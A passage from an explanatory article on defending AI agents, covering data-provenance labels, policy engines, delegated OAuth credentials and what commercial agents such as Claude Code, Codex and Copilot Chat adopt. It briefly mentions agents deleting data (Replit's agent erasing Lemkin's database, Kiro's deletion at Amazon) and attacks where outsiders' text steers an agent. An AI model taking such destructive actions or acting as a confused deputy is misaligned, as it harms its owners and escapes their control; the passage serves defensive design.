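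Sandboxes and tool rules can limit an agent's own mistakes, while labels mostly address attacks. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks can't replace human approval as a guard against errors such as a misread request. FIDES would probably have let Replit's agent delete Lemkin's database, because no outsider's text seems to have influenced the decision.

### Credentials and identity

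Labels are only as reliable as the information about who wrote the text. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address using DMARC, an email security standard. They also describe a finer integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. When the agent combines data, it merges the lists, so the label on a summary of emails from an accountant and a stranger would list both. A policy could then let the agent pay a bill only if the label on the bill's details lists the accountant alone. This policy would still fail if someone had taken over the accountant's mailbox, or if the accountant had pasted in a stranger's text.

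Most research systems don't consider hostile people who share an agent, which was the situation in *Agents of Chaos*. Michael and Roesner found that only GuardAgent, of the 21 systems, addresses it. Six of the systems don't specify a threat model, so it is unclear whom they are meant to stop.

Progent can rank policies by authority. If a company's rules take priority over an employee's, neither the employee nor the model can add a rule that allows a tool call the company forbids.

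The service that holds the data can also limit an agent's access through its credentials. If an agent uses its owner's password, the mail service can't distinguish the agent from the owner. A delegated credential gives the agent its own, narrower access, which the owner can withdraw without changing her password. The chatbots in Michael and Roesner's tests connected to Gmail this way, through the OAuth standard. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, also bases its authorization on OAuth.

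A credential that let the assistant read mail but not send it would protect the contract even if every check on the owner's computer failed. The owner would then have to send the summary herself. A separate credential with fewer rights could also have prevented the deletion Kiro carried out at Amazon.

Services don't always offer access that is narrow enough. Sharma and Grossman observe that a user who wants an agent to create one calendar event typically has to give it access to the whole calendar. An assistant that is allowed to send mail can still become a confused deputy, because its credential is valid no matter who prompted the message.

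### What products have adopted

Commercial agents mostly use the simpler of these ideas. The five that Michael and Roesner tested relied largely on fixed choices, approval prompts and automated reviewers. None let users write structured rules or label data, though closed-source products may run checks users can't see.

Claude Code, which was not one of the five, comes closer to Progent. Its deny rules block a tool call regardless of the model's judgement, but the user or an administrator has to write them, and they don't adapt to each request. By default, Codex combines a sandbox with approval prompts.

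FIDES and PRUDENTIA came mainly from researchers at Microsoft, which also owns GitHub. Yet in February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues wrote that GitHub's Copilot Chat runs read-only tools automatically and asks the user to approve the rest. To use labels, a company would have to decide how much to trust each source its agent reads, and the AgentDojo results suggest that some tasks would stop working or need more approvals.

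Owners who want stricter limits on a personal assistant can look to open-source projects such as IronCurtain, which Niels Provos released in February 2026 and which Michael and Roesner include in their review. The owner describes the permissions in plain language, a model translates them into rules, and ordinary code enforces them. The owner can revise the rules later, but she has to check that the translation matches what she meant.
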